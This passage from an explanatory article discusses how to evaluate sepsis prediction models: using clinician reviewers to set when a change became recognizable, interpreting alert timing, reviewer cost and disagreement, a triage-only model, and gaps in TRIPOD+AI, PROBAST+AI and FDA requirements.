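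Yang and colleagues give the example of patients three days after pancreatic surgery. Reviewers see only the observations, drain fluid measurements and laboratory results available by 6:00 a.m., and judge whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery. The evaluators mix records of patients who later had a complication with records of patients who didn't, and the reviewers don't know which are which. To prevent hindsight, either each reviewer reads a record in time order and locks every judgment before seeing more, or different reviewers judge different times.

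If *L* is the last time the reviewers said no and *U* is the first time they said yes, the change first became recognizable at some time *T*, where *L* < *T* ≤ *U*. From *T* onward, the patient counts as having had a departure, even after recovering.

Evaluators then score the model against this reference, where the correct answer at each time *t* is 1 if *T* ≤ *t* and 0 otherwise. They report how well the model ranks patients, how closely its estimates match the true rates, and how many false alerts it gives per patient-day. An alert for a departure that resolves on its own counts as correct, even though no complication follows. Evaluators would first need to recalibrate a model trained to predict a later complication, because a 30% risk of a complication isn't a 30% chance that something has already changed.

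They look at timing only after that. They compare the first time the model's estimate crosses the alert threshold with the interval and with a recognition proxy, then repeat the comparison with other proxies. The model has to run silently throughout, since a visible alert could change when clinicians act.

### Alerts at four different times

Suppose that reviewers find no departure in a patient's record at 6:00 a.m. but do find one at 10:00 a.m., and that a doctor orders a lactate test at 2:00 p.m. The meaning of the model's first alert depends on when it fires:

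| First alert | What evaluators can conclude |
|---|---|
| 5:00 a.m. | A forecast, because the change was not yet recognizable |
| 8:00 a.m. | Indeterminate, because the change may or may not have been recognizable |
| 11:00 a.m. | Recognition, with a lead of three hours over the order |
| 3:00 p.m. | Late, an hour after the order |

The 8:00 alert came six hours before the order, but evaluators can't tell whether the model detected a change that was already recognizable or predicted one. Another review at 8:00 might have settled it. The clinicians' delay is also uncertain, since they ordered the test somewhere between four and eight hours after the change became recognizable.

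If the hospital recorded a complication at 10:00 p.m., the usual method would give even the 3:00 p.m. alert seven hours of lead time. The choice of proxy matters just as much. If a nurse had written "looks septic" at 10:30 a.m., the 11:00 a.m. alert would come three hours before the order but half an hour after the note.

Early alerts mean little without the score from the second step. The Duke model raised an alarm for almost everyone within an hour of arrival, so its alarms would have come before most lactate orders, but its false alerts would have shown that it wasn't predicting accurately.

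The timing comparison leaves out patients whose departure nobody recognized, because they have no proxy. These patients most need a warning, though the second step does include them. The reviewers may also be influenced by clinicians' suspicions. For example, they might answer yes at 10:00 a.m. partly because the record shows a blood pressure reading every fifteen minutes. Yang and colleagues accept that the reference may draw on observations clinicians made because they were concerned, so a model could pass all three steps and still depend on that concern.

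### The cost of reviewers, and their disagreements

The procedure is still an untested proposal, and Yang and colleagues say that its cost and reliability will need checking for each task.

The reviews could take a lot of clinicians' time. If reviewers judge 200 patients every four hours for three days, they make 3,600 judgments. At five minutes each, that takes 300 hours of work by a qualified clinician, or 600 if two people judge every record. Yang and colleagues would let the second reviewer repeat only a sample chosen in advance, as long as it covers every kind of result and not just alerts or disagreements. Repeating a fifth of the judgments would bring the total to 360 hours. But if 4% of patients have sepsis, 200 patients chosen at random include only about eight cases. Evaluators can add more septic patients if they weight the results to reflect the usual proportion of patients with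 sepsis.

Reviewers also disagree. When Prasad and colleagues had two people independently read emergency department notes, the median agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but the reviewers were answering questions such as whether the notes mentioned a symptom, which is easier than judging whether a patient has departed from the expected course.

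The way evaluators combine physicians' diagnoses can change a model's score. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a summary of the device's regulatory file, lists an AUROC of 0.81 when a majority of three physicians decided who had sepsis and 0.84 when all three had to agree. The difference is small, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

The rule for combining reviewers' judgments could matter more for timing. Suppose none of three reviewers sees a departure at 6:00 a.m., two do at 10:00 and all three do at 2:00 p.m. Under a majority rule, the change became recognizable by 10:00, and the 11:00 alert has its three-hour lead. Under a unanimity rule, it became recognizable sometime between 10:00 and 2:00, so the same alert is indeterminate. Yang and colleagues ask evaluators to choose the rule in advance and publish the reviewers' original disagreements.

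### A sepsis model for triage

Developers can avoid much of this trouble by using only inputs that are available for every patient when the model runs. Prasad and colleagues did this for emergency departments, where patients may wait a long time before anyone examines them. Staff take one set of vital signs from nearly every patient at triage, so the presence and number of readings don't reveal whether staff were worried about a patient.

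Their "Bland Model" used age, sex and triage measurements such as temperature, breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. A second model also used whether the patient had a major chronic illness, and the answers to three yes/no questions: whether anyone had reported fatigue or confusion, whether the record showed a concern about bacterial infection before arrival, and whether the patient had a typical combination of symptoms, such as flank pain with fever. The researchers compared both with qSOFA, a simple bedside score:

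| | AUROC, held-out patients | AUROC, later patients at four hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| qSOFA | 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Bland Model | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Bland Model's inputs plus chronic illness and three questions | 0.83 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

The sepsis model that coded missing tests as −9,999 had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, so the safer design seems to lower AUROC by 0.10 to 0.20. The true loss is probably smaller, because the two teams studied different patients and some of the higher score may have come from clinicians' decisions to order tests, which no model can use at triage.

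The lower accuracy would still mean many false alarms. At the threshold meant for screening, the model with the questions caught 79% of septic patients on average and did not flag 67% of the others. About half of its alerts were correct, but the researchers had added many likely sepsis cases to the sample. About 4% of the patients they chose at random for the later test had sepsis. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about one alert in eleven would be correct. The real figure might be higher, because many of the added patients without sepsis looked as if they had it.

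One of the three questions, whether there was concern about infection before arrival, also brings back a care-process signal, because the concern may mean that another doctor already suspected an infection and referred the patient. The model can legitimately use this signal at triage, but the signal won't help a patient who walks in without a referral. The answers came from chart reviewers, who read the triage note and the emergency clinician's first account of the illness. Busy staff might answer less carefully.

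Prasad and colleagues suggest using the Bland Model to prompt staff to consider a lactate test or to recheck the vital signs within an hour. A more accurate model could then use the results. But its developers would have to train it on records from after the prompts began, because the prompts would change what a lactate order indicates about a patient.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

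*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers should report about a prediction model. Under the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), researchers should state when in a patient's care clinicians should use the model. They should also state how and when staff measured each input, which should be no later than that point. They should report the number of missing values, any assumptions about why they are missing, and what to do when an input is unavailable in daily practice. In some cases, they may need to confirm that no input helped define the outcome or stands in for it.

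The checklist has no question about why someone took a measurement, or how well the model performs before clinicians act. The developers of the lactate model could truthfully report that every order came before the prediction. Honest answers to two of the questions would still expose the problem. They would show that the model was for use on arrival and that its only input was an order, so it would have no input at that point.

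Reviewers of published models often use a related tool, PROBAST+AI, to judge the risk of bias. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the tool covers whether inputs are available at the time of intended use and whether data have leaked. Both checks again concern timing, so a model that used a culture order placed at 1:00 to raise an alert at 1:20 would pass them.

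The FDA (2024) set binding rules for sepsis software when it authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Companies must test a device on data that represent its intended patients and conditions of use, justify how they decided who had sepsis, and analyze what happens when inputs are missing. The label must describe the inputs and any situations where the device may perform worse than expected. After the device goes on sale, companies must monitor its performance and look for the causes of any change.

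None of these rules mentions why an input exists or whether clinicians had already acted, though the requirement to test under the intended conditions could arguably cover both. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's device for patients "regardless of whether sepsis is suspected", so a strict reader might expect a separate result for patients without a culture, lactate or antibiotic order. The rules also don't require a company to name the event from which it measures lead time. Bayesian Health's comparison with "traditional methods", which Healthcare Dive also reports, could refer to a doctor's first suspicion, a recorded diagnosis or another alert.

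The rule on missing inputs comes closest to a test for care-process signals. To imitate a patient whom no clinician suspects of having the condition, a company could remove all the orders, treatments and consultation requests at once and report how far the score falls. But the rule doesn't specify which inputs to remove, so a company could presumably meet it by removing a few at random.
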